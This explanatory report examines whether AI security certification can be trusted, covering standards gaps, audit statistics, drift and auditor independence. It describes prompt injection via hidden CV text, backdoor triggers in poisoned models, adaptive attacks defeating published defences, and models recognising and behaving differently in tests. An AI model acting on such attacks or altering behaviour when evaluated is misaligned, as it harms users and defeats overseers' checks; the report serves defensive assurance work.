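ALTAI also has the worst score, 0.51, on an index that is supposed to measure exposure to attack. The researchers calculated it by multiplying each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, then adding up the results. This measures how varied the concerns are and almost nothing about attackers. The score is high when most concerns have the same cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do, and a document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the maximum.

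The scoring depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge. They agreed closely on which passages contained a concern (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that statistic does not cover the risk ratings, where they settled differences by discussion. Four industry experts then spent about an hour each checking some of the concerns, mainly the riskiest. They rejected a few, including nine about NIST's framework that they thought AI and cybersecurity specialists could handle adequately.

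Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the concerns with real incidents, but they do not show that the companies involved had followed any of the three documents. Several of the incidents, such as the British exam-grading scandal of 2020, were not attacks. Nobody can obtain a certificate against any of the three documents either. The study does support their modest conclusion that these documents were not written as security standards, and that an organisation that uses them as such will find many of the instructions too vague.

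Advocates can add that ordinary standards do no better when examined this way. Madhavan and colleagues mention an earlier audit of three digital compliance standards that found 148 issues.

According to *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), ISO/IEC 42001 lacks a mature library of controls matched to specific attacks on AI, which is why the firm with the shopping assistant had to devise its best control itself. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares NIST's framework with several others and finds that none of them defines how to get from evidence to a reproducible security result, so two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same test records.

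A more convincing gap analysis would take a list of known attacks and check which ones each standard's controls would stop. The obvious list is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI from the American research organisation MITRE. But *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes it as incomplete, particularly on systems of several agents and on attacks that combine text with images or sound. ATLAS also relies on documented attacks, so a standard that covered every entry could still miss new ones. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, call for clear rules on how to classify AI weaknesses. Until people agree on those rules, the results of each gap analysis will depend partly on which list it uses.

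### Whether a badge makes people less watchful

The third argument is that a buyer who sees a certificate may skip the questions that would have revealed a problem, such as whether the audit covered the product at all. This could happen even if the auditors did excellent work. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed spoke of having to put "blind faith" in third parties' compliance.

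Certificates may make regulators less vigilant too. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, as Dhiman notes, although the state replaced that law in 2026. A regulator that relies on auditors will also miss what they miss. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors in AI companies was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Edwards was not talking about certificates, but a regulator that accepts a captured auditor's verdict without further checks is indirectly subject to the same capture.

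Advocates reply that certificates can hardly make these buyers less careful. The small online shop, for example, has no security staff and would probably take the supplier's word without a certificate. The interviews fit this reply and the sceptics' argument equally well, because people who *have to* rely on blind faith may have no way to check. It would take experiments, such as those on the trust seals that online shops display, to find out whether badges change what buyers do.

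Some of the people who rely on certificates also have money at stake. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now ask for evidence of assurance, and insurers consider it when deciding on cover. An insurer that accepted a worthless certificate would have to pay the resulting claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a credible standard must actually reduce harm, and considers such a standard difficult but achievable for AI. The risk of paying claims may keep insurers watchful, but this helps the small shop only if it learns what the insurers find.

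### Who can afford a certificate

Certification has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more staff and sales. By Sensiba's figures for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, an organisation with several roles needs 0.65 auditor days per person if ten people work on AI, but 0.1 if 175 do. The smaller organisation therefore pays for 6.5 times as much audit time per person, in addition to the cost of preparing documents and fixing faults.

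The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, as a cautionary example from cybersecurity. In a 2021 survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Such a delay would be impractical for a start-up that changes its AI assistant every few weeks.

Overlapping standards add to compliance costs. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a supplier that follows ISO/IEC 27090 for international customers and the draft European standard prEN 18282 for the AI Act has to work out for itself how their requirements correspond. No official body will confirm that its mapping is correct. A large company can give the task to its compliance department, but in a firm with 40 employees it may fall to the engineer who would otherwise be testing the AI assistant.

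Advocates reply that small firms also have the most to gain. One certificate can replace many of the answers to large customers' questionnaires, and an unknown supplier needs someone to vouch for it because it can't sell on its reputation as a well-known one can. The UK government thinks certifying assurance processes against global standards could give British assurance firms better access to foreign markets, although it warns that the time and cost may keep smaller firms from getting certified.

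Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger depends on whether certificates stay optional. A small firm can now skip the certificate if its customers do not ask for one. If a law or every large buyer required it, the firm would have to pay for it or leave the market. The audit times and the Common Criteria survey do not measure what happens to firms without certificates, so they cannot show how many AI firms would leave.

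### The questions that divide the four positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about AI systems, auditors and buyers:

- Can an auditor find out how well an AI system resists attack, or only whether its supplier tests it? Common technical requirements would be worth far more if the answer were the former.
- How long does a finding stay true after the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools? Defenders of management-system certificates are betting that good habits outlast any one version.
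- Are there enough auditors who understand AI, and can they afford to fail the companies that pay them or give them access? The case for auditing frontier developers from the inside depends on this most of all.
- Do a shopping assistant and a frontier model face threats similar enough for one baseline to cover both?
- Do certified companies have fewer or less serious incidents than similar companies without a certificate, and do their customers check less? Sceptics would have to give up much of their case if certificates clearly reduced harm.

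Facts alone cannot settle the further legal question of how much a certificate should count in a company's favour when something goes wrong.

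## Can an auditor test whether an AI system is secure?

An auditor can test many of the controls around an AI system and can often show that the system is insecure. But no current test can show that a system built on a language model will resist a determined attacker. A certificate can therefore support some security claims much better than others, and how well it supports a claim depends first on how the requirements are worded.

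### Requirements with and without a pass mark

ETSI's European baseline standard contains both kinds of requirement. The provision on hashes is easy to check because auditors who run the calculation on the same model file will get the same answer, and a developer who disputes it can repeat the calculation.

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify which attacks, how many attempts or how skilled an attacker. One auditor might therefore be satisfied after 20 failed attacks, while another might work for a week and find one that succeeds, and both could defend their verdicts.

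However, provision 5.1.3-4 allows for a higher risk remaining after companies apply controls. The two provisions are compatible only if "withstand" means something less than resisting every attack. The standard doesn't contain a pass mark for how much resistance is enough.

For provision 5.1.2-2, ETSI (2025) suggests modelling the threats, choosing standard controls, writing test cases for each control and planning for failures. This advice comes from its guide to the earlier specification, which words the provision the same way. The guide does not explain how to verify conformity, which ETSI has assigned to a separate specification. Without a threshold, auditors will probably check only whether the company took such measures, and a buyer cannot learn from that whether the system withstands attacks.

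### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a shopper writes to the shopping assistant, the software joins the firm's standing instructions, the shopper's message and any help pages into one sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats. Developers can label some of the text as data, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the labelled text only as data.

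In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about this by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. The usual fix for SQL injection would not help, because it relies on the database handling commands and data differently, which a language model does not do.

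David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model and may never be able to. Companies should therefore make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

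Developers have made attacks less likely to succeed, partly by training models to prioritise their operators' instructions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks taken from a public contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Training reduces how often a model obeys instructions in untrusted text, but it doesn't create a barrier that an auditor could inspect.

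### Why poisoned data is hard to find

Another reason data poisoning is difficult to detect is that each training text changes a great many weights very slightly, and later texts change them again. Nobody can afterwards identify the weights that came from a particular web page, so an auditor who receives the finished model cannot search it for a malicious document the way they could search a database.

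The auditor can examine the model's behaviour instead, but an attacker may have made the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. If the trigger is a three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour. Researchers have cleverer ways to search, but a search that finds nothing does not rule out a trigger.

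ETSI recommends that system operators analyse their logs for signs of poisoning and watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour. This may work if someone poisons the data between two versions, but if the data were already poisoned before the first release, there would be no change to notice. The standard also recommends being able to restore a "known good state", which requires knowing which state was good.

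An audit for poisoning therefore has to focus on the data's history. The auditor can check where the data came from, who could alter them and whether the developer screened them before training. Even complete records do not prove that the model has not been poisoned. The firm with the shopping assistant has no such records to show its auditor, because its supplier holds them.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

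Suppose an auditor sends the shopping assistant 300 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because 300 attempts at that rate would all fail about one time in twenty. At the same rate, 100,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper bound on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence.

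The table applies the same reasoning to other tests, including the firm's test of 20 messages and a competitor's test in which 10 of 5,000 messages succeed.

| Attempts | Successful attacks | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in 100,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.34% | 340 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 60 |
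| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 1 |

The firm with a perfect record has the weakest evidence because it ran only 20 tests. Its results are compatible with an attack success rate 40 times as high as the upper bound for the competitor, which recorded 10 failures. A certificate that required firms to pass every test would favour the firm that tested least.

Running more tests may not solve the problem, even though software can easily send 300,000 messages, because the calculation depends on two assumptions that rarely hold in security. One is that the attempts are independent. If the auditor sends 300 versions of the same trick, they may all fail for the same reason, in which case the auditor learns little more than from a single attempt.

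The other assumption is that real attacks resemble the test messages. Real attackers can see what happens, change the message and try again. Once they find a message that works, they can send it to every shop that uses the assistant. That message may succeed close to 100 per cent of the time, even if thousands of others failed. The bound of 1 per cent applies only to messages chosen in the same way as the auditor's, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

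### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own rules. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. For one defence, it rose from 2 per cent in a fixed test to 96 per cent.

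The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of them. An auditor who used only automated attacks could therefore have passed systems that people knew how to break. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

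Other studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises earlier research in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8 per cent of the time. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset.

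He and colleagues also trained a new defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but an attack they did not test might succeed more often. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' own tests.

An auditor can also conclude that a defence is strong when the attack used to test it was weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test defended models with a published tool for adaptive attacks. In most cases the tool received no signal it could learn from, so it made no progress. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defences work, and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Audit reports should likewise not count an attack that made no progress as evidence that a defence works.

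In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the newest evidence that a test's result depends heavily on the attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an AI attacker tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, three weaker attackers failed in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each. An auditor who used one of these attackers could have reported, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 3 per cent of such scenarios were vulnerable. Against the same model, the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries, and in 34 when allowed up to 320.

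The researchers switched off the defences outside the model and counted actions that might do no harm, so these figures do not show how often attacks succeed against Google's products. Success rates were much lower in a smaller test of an older Gemini model with those defences on, but a version of the new attacker still succeeded three times as often as a published attack tool, in 6 of 80 scenarios rather than 2.

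### When a model recognises the test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model was scored on how reliably it rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

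The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models and found that all of them represented test prompts differently from prompts in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

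A model might be more careful during a test, or less careful because nothing real is at stake. Li and colleagues warn that either would make the results a poor guide to real use.

An assistant can easily detect a test if the auditor creates a shop called "Test Shop" and sends it 300 hostile messages in an afternoon. The auditor can make detection harder by copying a real shop, with realistic orders and a few hostile messages among ordinary ones, and could then compare the assistant's behaviour with logs of real conversations. Even so, the auditor cannot be sure that the assistant did not detect the test.

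### Testing the controls around the model

Some tests avoid all these difficulties because they do not involve the model. The firm with the shopping assistant says the assistant can open only the orders of the shopper who is logged in. To check this, the auditor can use the assistant's login for one shopper to request another shopper's order directly from the database. The database should deny the request. This test has a clear pass mark, and another auditor can repeat it.

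David C recommends such safeguards, which consist of ordinary program code and work the same way every time. The NCSC post also passes on a rule for designers that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges while it does so. This rule is easy to apply to the shopping assistant. An office assistant would have to lose access to the rest of the mailbox while reading e-mails from strangers, which would make it much less useful.

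Another approach is to have the system plan its actions before it reads any outside text, so that the text cannot redirect it. He and colleagues mention this approach but did not include it in their comparison. It probably suits tasks with predictable steps, such as looking up an order, better than tasks in which the next step depends on the contents of an e-mail.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for controls outside the model. The researchers tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in the application's code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, blocked every leak, over 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and a program can probably recognise a known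 password more easily than a paraphrased business plan. The result so far supports checks for specific, recognisable information more than filters in general.

The ETSI guide suggests finding out which limits a system needs by listing all its connections and permissions and asking a security specialist what harm these could cause. As with the inventory of assets, an auditor can compare that list with the actual system without judging how well the model resists attacks.

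### Reporting a rate instead of a pass

For the risks that remain, an auditor can report a measured rate, such as "An attacker of this strength succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each". Nobody can support the general claim that "the system resists prompt injection". The report would also have to identify the version tested and the defences that were switched on.

It should also include how often the assistant still did its job. He et al. measure this separately, because a system that refused every request would stop all attacks but be useless. A shop needs to know whether the assistant can still find an order after a hostile message appears in the conversation.

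Success rates are difficult to compare, however. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that a success rate describes one test session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the test to estimate the rate. They also warn against comparing different applications by a single rate, because the attacks have to fit what each application does. Rates of 2 per cent for a banking chatbot and 4 per cent for a shopping assistant would not show which was more secure.

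According to CADE, ETSI's method for continuous assessment turns legal requirements into measurable criteria. The method could help auditors notice when attacks start to succeed more often, but it would not make the attacks used in the test any stronger. Buyers should read a measured attack success rate as evidence of what attackers can already achieve, not as an upper limit, because a better attacker may achieve more.

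### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A standard could require the supplier to write one and the auditor to look for gaps in it. The supplier would then have to describe the tests, controls and remaining risks in one place and explain why the tests and controls are sufficient.

The best safety case for the shopping assistant would assume that prompt injection sometimes succeeds. The firm would cite the database permissions, and the auditor's test of them, to argue that attackers cannot read other people's orders. Refunds need a different argument, because the assistant has to be able to approve them. Suppose the firm adds a limit, enforced outside the model, of 20 automatic refunds per shop per day. If each refund is 50 euros, an attacker who fully controlled the assistant could take 1,000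 euros a day from a shop, or 7,000 euros before a weekly check. The shop can decide whether it could bear that loss without anyone having to estimate how often attacks succeed.

The auditor would then test the refund limit and ask whether the weekly check would reveal the fraud. If staff look at only ten refunds out of several hundred, they might miss it, and the loss could continue for weeks. The auditor should also look for harms that the firm left out, such as the assistant sending shoppers to a fraudulent website. This takes more skill than ticking off clauses, and two auditors may still disagree about whether an argument is good enough.

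Frontier developers also write safety cases, and much of the evidence in them comes from tests of the developers' models. Li and colleagues see a model's ability to recognise tests as a threat to these cases, because an argument based on good behaviour in tests fails if the model behaves differently elsewhere. A case that relies on limits outside the model is less exposed to this problem.

The method stops working for the office assistant. Because of the permissions the assistant needs, its supplier cannot argue that a successful attack would do little harm, so it would have to argue that attacks almost never succeed. No current test can support that claim. The supplier could require the owner to approve every message before the assistant sends it, though this would make the assistant less convenient. If the supplier rejects such limits and the owner cannot accept the risk, the auditor should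 conclude that the safety case has failed, even if the assistant resisted every attack in the test.

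## How long does an audit finding hold when the system changes?

An attack rate measured in March describes the assistant as it was then. By June the assistant may still run on the same model but behave differently because the firm has changed other parts of the system. Findings about how an organisation works usually last until the next yearly audit, but a measured attack rate can become useless within days. A buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether this has happened.

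### What can change without a new model

Configuration drift occurs when small changes gradually move a running system away from its documented or tested settings. The people making these changes may not think of them as security matters.

The standing instructions are the easiest to change. Suppose a manager at the firm with the shopping assistant adds a line telling it to be generous with upset shoppers. An attacker who pretends to be upset may now get a refund that the tested version refused. ETSI's baseline standard (2025) only recommends that developers log such edits, so an auditor may not be able to tell when the line appeared.

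Staff may also loosen a filter because it blocks genuine complaints. Any attack rate the auditor measured with the stricter filter then no longer applies.

A new tool can invalidate a finding even if attacks succeed as often as before. Once the assistant can change delivery addresses, an attack that used to produce a rude reply can redirect a parcel. A new data source gives attackers another way to reach the assistant. The shop's staff write the help pages it reads, but if it starts reading product reviews, anyone who can post a review can use it to give the assistant an instruction.

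Some AI services also use a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time against the strong model and 10 per cent of the time against the cheap one. If the cheap model handles a tenth of the messages, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent. If the firm raises that share to six tenths to save money, the overall rate rises to 6.4 per cent, although neither model has changed. An attacker who learns to write messages that look easy will succeed 10 per cent of the time in both cases, because the router sends those messages to the cheap model.

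Even if the firm changes nothing at all, its measured rate goes out of date as attackers find better methods.

### When the supplier replaces the model

The largest change happens when the supplier retires the model and offers a successor, which the firm does not control. If 300 hostile messages all failed against the old model, the auditor could put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate of such messages. The firm has no such bound for the new model until it repeats the test. Even if the successor is more robust on average, some messages that failed against the old model may succeed against it.

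The supplier largely decides how much time the firm has to test a changed model. ETSI's standard recommends that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering preview access or numbered versions of the programming interface. Numbered versions let the firm keep using the old model while it tests the new one; without them, the assistant may change before the firm has tested it. The standard also requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model, which the firm cannot do if it learns of the change afterwards.

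The findings about controls outside the model, such as the database permissions and the refund limit, still hold when the model changes. If the firm built its safety case on these controls, it has little to redo. The supplier of the office assistant, whose case would depend on a very low attack rate, has to start again with every new model. The certifier DNV's *AssuranceOps* warns that companies that maintain safety cases by hand often update them so sporadically that the cases eventually no longer represent the running system.

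The firm's certifier may not hear about the new model. A certified company must report major changes, but a new model doesn't change the firm's policies or procedures, so the firm might decide it has nothing to report.

### Thirty releases between two audits

If the firm's supplier kept releasing four models every seven weeks, it would release about 30 between two yearly surveillance audits. Even if the firm adopted only one in ten, it would change models three times between audits, in addition to making its own edits.

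*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes the usual six to twelve months between audits as a substantial period of exposure. The gap matters more for some findings than for others.

| Finding | What can end it | Is a yearly check enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have had training in AI security | Staff turnover, new kinds of attack | Usually |
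| Managers follow the release procedure | A reorganisation, pressure to release faster | Usually |
| The assistant can open only the current shopper's orders | A change to its permissions or tools | No, but a program can repeat the test every day |
| At most 1 per cent of hostile messages succeed | A new model, instruction, filter, router, tool or data source, or a better attacker | No |

### How ETSI TS 104 008 works

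ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), published in January, specifies how to repeat much of an audit automatically. ETSI (2026) argued in its launch statement that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that companies keep updating and retraining. The specification is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not require them to use it.

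The company collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. Where they conflict, the law takes precedence. To turn each requirement into something software can measure, the company assigns it to a broad quality such as privacy or cybersecurity, identifies the risks, and chooses a metric for each resulting requirement. It also decides how and how often to measure each metric, and has to justify any pass mark by how people will use the system. All of this goes into a machine-readable file that configures the checking software.

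From then on, the software collects evidence such as log files, configuration files and samples of the system's output. It compares the measurements with the pass marks and updates a report and the system's conformity status. When a check fails, the company must correct the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI's first worked example is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies.

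| Step | Entry for the ticket assistant |
|---|---|
| Source | Data protection law and the AI Act |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Frequency | Every week and whenever the company deploys a new version |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data |
| Pass mark | At most 0.5% |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, "conformant" |

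The requirement allows no personal data, but the pass mark allows it in one entry out of 200. The assistant passed in July at a rate equivalent to 300 flagged entries per 100,000 checked. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. However, the metric counts only what the scanner detects, so a company could improve its score by using a scanner that misses more.

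New deployments, scheduled dates and events such as a security anomaly or a sudden drop in performance all trigger a reassessment. In the second example, a program forecasts sales for an online retailer, and the software checks every day whether current data still resemble the training data. It uses the population stability index, which compares the share of the data in each category then and now. If a category grew from half of all orders to three quarters, and the only other category shrank to a quarter, the index would be

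(0.75 − 0.5) × ln(0.75/0.5) + (0.25 − 0.5) × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.27

In the example, the same value, 0.27, exceeds a limit of 0.20. The system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to carry out its plan, which includes retraining the model on recent data. Retraining makes sense if customers' tastes have changed. But if an attacker caused the shift by feeding in false orders, retraining would build the attack into the model, so someone has to find the cause first.

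The auditor does less than in an ordinary audit. The company defines the scope, leads the work on metrics and runs the software. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices and then assesses the evidence. In a self-assessment, the company also assesses the evidence itself. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's own software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives.

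This gives the company an opportunity to tamper with the evidence. ETSI makes the company liable for the evidence's integrity. An earlier account of the method, *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023), went further and proposed that the auditor compute hashes of the code and settings that produce the evidence. The auditor would have to verify the set-up again whenever the company changed it. This would make tampering harder but bring back some of the delay that automation should remove.

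ETSI's specification also inherits a weakness from ISO/IEC 27001. If a company accepts a risk, the assessment no longer covers that risk. A firm that accepted the risk of prompt injection could therefore remain "conformant" for years without ever measuring that risk.

For bought components, the company's software can query the supplier's own assessment results. The firm with the shopping assistant could then learn within minutes that its model no longer conforms, but only if the supplier provides an interface for these queries.

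### What the trials found

Knoblauch and Großmann report on a pilot of the approach in EU-SEC, a cloud security project. The pilot covered two services through which banks and regulators exchanged sensitive personal data. Software gathered evidence from both services and checked it against selected requirements, and the certifying body issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. The researchers concluded that the approach was technically feasible, though people still had to interpret the requirements and do part of the assessment.

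The trial on AI was smaller. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images. The researchers used part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices to illustrate how to assess the system against such guidelines. To find out whether continuous checks catch more failures than yearly audits, researchers would have to follow similar systems under each for a year or more.

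Knoblauch and Großmann have since extended the framework to general-purpose models in *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026). Fraunhofer FOKUS, which chairs the responsible ETSI working group, says the group is developing audit procedures and test methods that companies can use.

### Conditions that end a finding

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the shopping assistant, an auditor might write that at most 1 per cent of a given kind of hostile message succeeds, as long as the firm keeps the same model version, instructions, filter, tools and data sources. The firm could compute a hash of these settings, and software could withdraw the finding as soon as the hash changed. The auditor should also set a time limit,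 perhaps 90 days, because attackers improve even if the settings stay the same.

Brundage and colleagues would assess governance and safety culture thoroughly at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as configuration drift. They would not repeat the whole audit after every change.

A firm that edits its instructions every week would rarely have a valid attack rate under such strict conditions. The auditor could test several versions of the instructions and let the finding cover small variations, though it is hard to know in advance which variations are small. Buyers also need to learn when a finding has lapsed. Knoblauch and Großmann propose that the certification body keep a registry of each certificate's current status and scope, and such a registry would also work for lapsed findings.

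ETSI's baseline standard takes a simpler approach. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends retesting after a major update as if it were a new version. But the standard does not define "major", and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call an update minor. Another provision partly closes this gap by requiring companies to reconsider threats and manage the risks whenever they add or update a setting. If the firm loosens its filter, it therefore has to reconsider the risks but does not have to repeat the attack tests.

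The ETSI rule costs small firms less. The advantage of expiry conditions is that the auditor sets them before anyone knows which update will be inconvenient to test. In either case, the size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs a new audit. A single added permission can matter more than thousands of lines of new code. It would be better to decide by what the change affects. A new tool would require a fresh check of permissions, and a new model or router would require new attack tests, but a spelling correction on a help page would need no new checks.

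### Whether continuous checks measure only what is easy

One objection to continuous assessment is that companies will measure whatever software can count and neglect the rest. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (Knoblauch, 2023), written by the method's developers, acknowledges that the choice of metrics can be subjective and that some things that matter for quality cannot be measured. ETSI's criteria reflect this limit, because they say that a source of requirements should allow a company to derive metrics and contain elements that it can audit continuously. For example, a company would find it hard to assess in this way whether its engineers dare to tell their manager about a mistake.

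Neither of ETSI's worked examples involves an attacker. Knoblauch's slides do include a target for attacks, a "10% resilience improvement", but despite its precision, the target may require little. On one reading, a system that obeyed 50 of 100 hostile messages could meet it by obeying 45.

Software can still run useful attack tests. Suppose the firm sends the assistant 300 hostile messages after every change. If a change raises the attacks' true success rate to 2 per cent, the probability that at least one message succeeds is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8 per cent, assuming that the attempts are independent. If the rate rises only to 0.1 per cent, the probability is 26 per cent. The test would miss many small mistakes but catch most large ones on the day they happen, which a yearly audit cannot do. The auditor should keep some of the messages secret and replace them regularly, or the firm may have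 an assistant that resists only those 300.

The objection is strongest when the company chooses its own metrics, as it does under ETSI's specification. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics, because a company that could lose its certificate over a poor result has a reason to choose metrics that are easy to meet. If the company chooses, the auditor should at least review its choice at every yearly visit and ask which risks have no metric.

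## Can auditors of AI be competent and independent?

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and most outside assessments of AI work this way. A company that finds its certifier too strict can switch to another, but the customers who rely on the certificate have no say in the choice.

A certifier's income from a client can affect the audit result even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose a certifier earns 20,000 euros from a client over three years and thinks there is a 50% chance the client will leave if the auditors insist on an expensive correction. Insisting then costs the certifier 10,000 euros on average. Suppose also that a scandal over a lenient decision would cost it 500,000 euros in lost business, but that only one in 100 such decisions is discovered. Being lenient then costs 5,000 euros on average, so a certifier that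 considered only money would be lenient.

These figures are invented, and many auditors care about their reputation or want to do honest work. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the bias may be unconscious, and they think financial auditing had become rubber-stamping in this way before the 2008 crisis. A lack of competence makes the problem worse, because an auditor who doesn't understand how an AI assistant works has to ask the client's engineers to explain it and will then find it hard to contradict them.

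### What the rules require, and who enforces them

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers, treats payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. It allows such payment but requires certifiers to identify and document threats to impartiality, including those from ownership, finances, shared staff and sales commissions, and to show how they reduce them. Certifiers must not advise clients on building their management systems, and a person who has advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. Certifiers also must not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if the client uses a particular consultancy.

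To ensure competence, the certifier sets criteria for each type of management system, checks that its auditors and decision-makers meet them, and monitors their work. ISO/IEC 42006 adds criteria for AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links this addition to the certification market being new. ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. An auditor could know all four subjects well but have no experience of attempting a prompt injection.

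Accreditation bodies enforce these rules, partly by watching some of the audits. A certifier that knows an observer is coming will probably send a good team and follow the procedure, so these visits reveal more about what it can do than about what it usually does. Certifiers also pay accreditation bodies for this supervision, so wherever certifiers can choose between accreditation bodies, those bodies have the same incentive problem as the certifiers.

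It is hard to tell how often certifiers lose their accreditation for poor work. The American accreditation body ANAB publishes its suspensions and withdrawals, but it lists the reason for most recent entries as "voluntary", which might include certifiers that left to avoid an investigation. Accreditation bodies do sometimes act, as when the UK's suspended one of TWI Certification's accreditations in July 2026 over what the company calls "verification matters". According to the company's notice to customers, *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026), it cannot issue accredited certificates until the suspension ends. However, that accreditation is for certifying people, not management systems.

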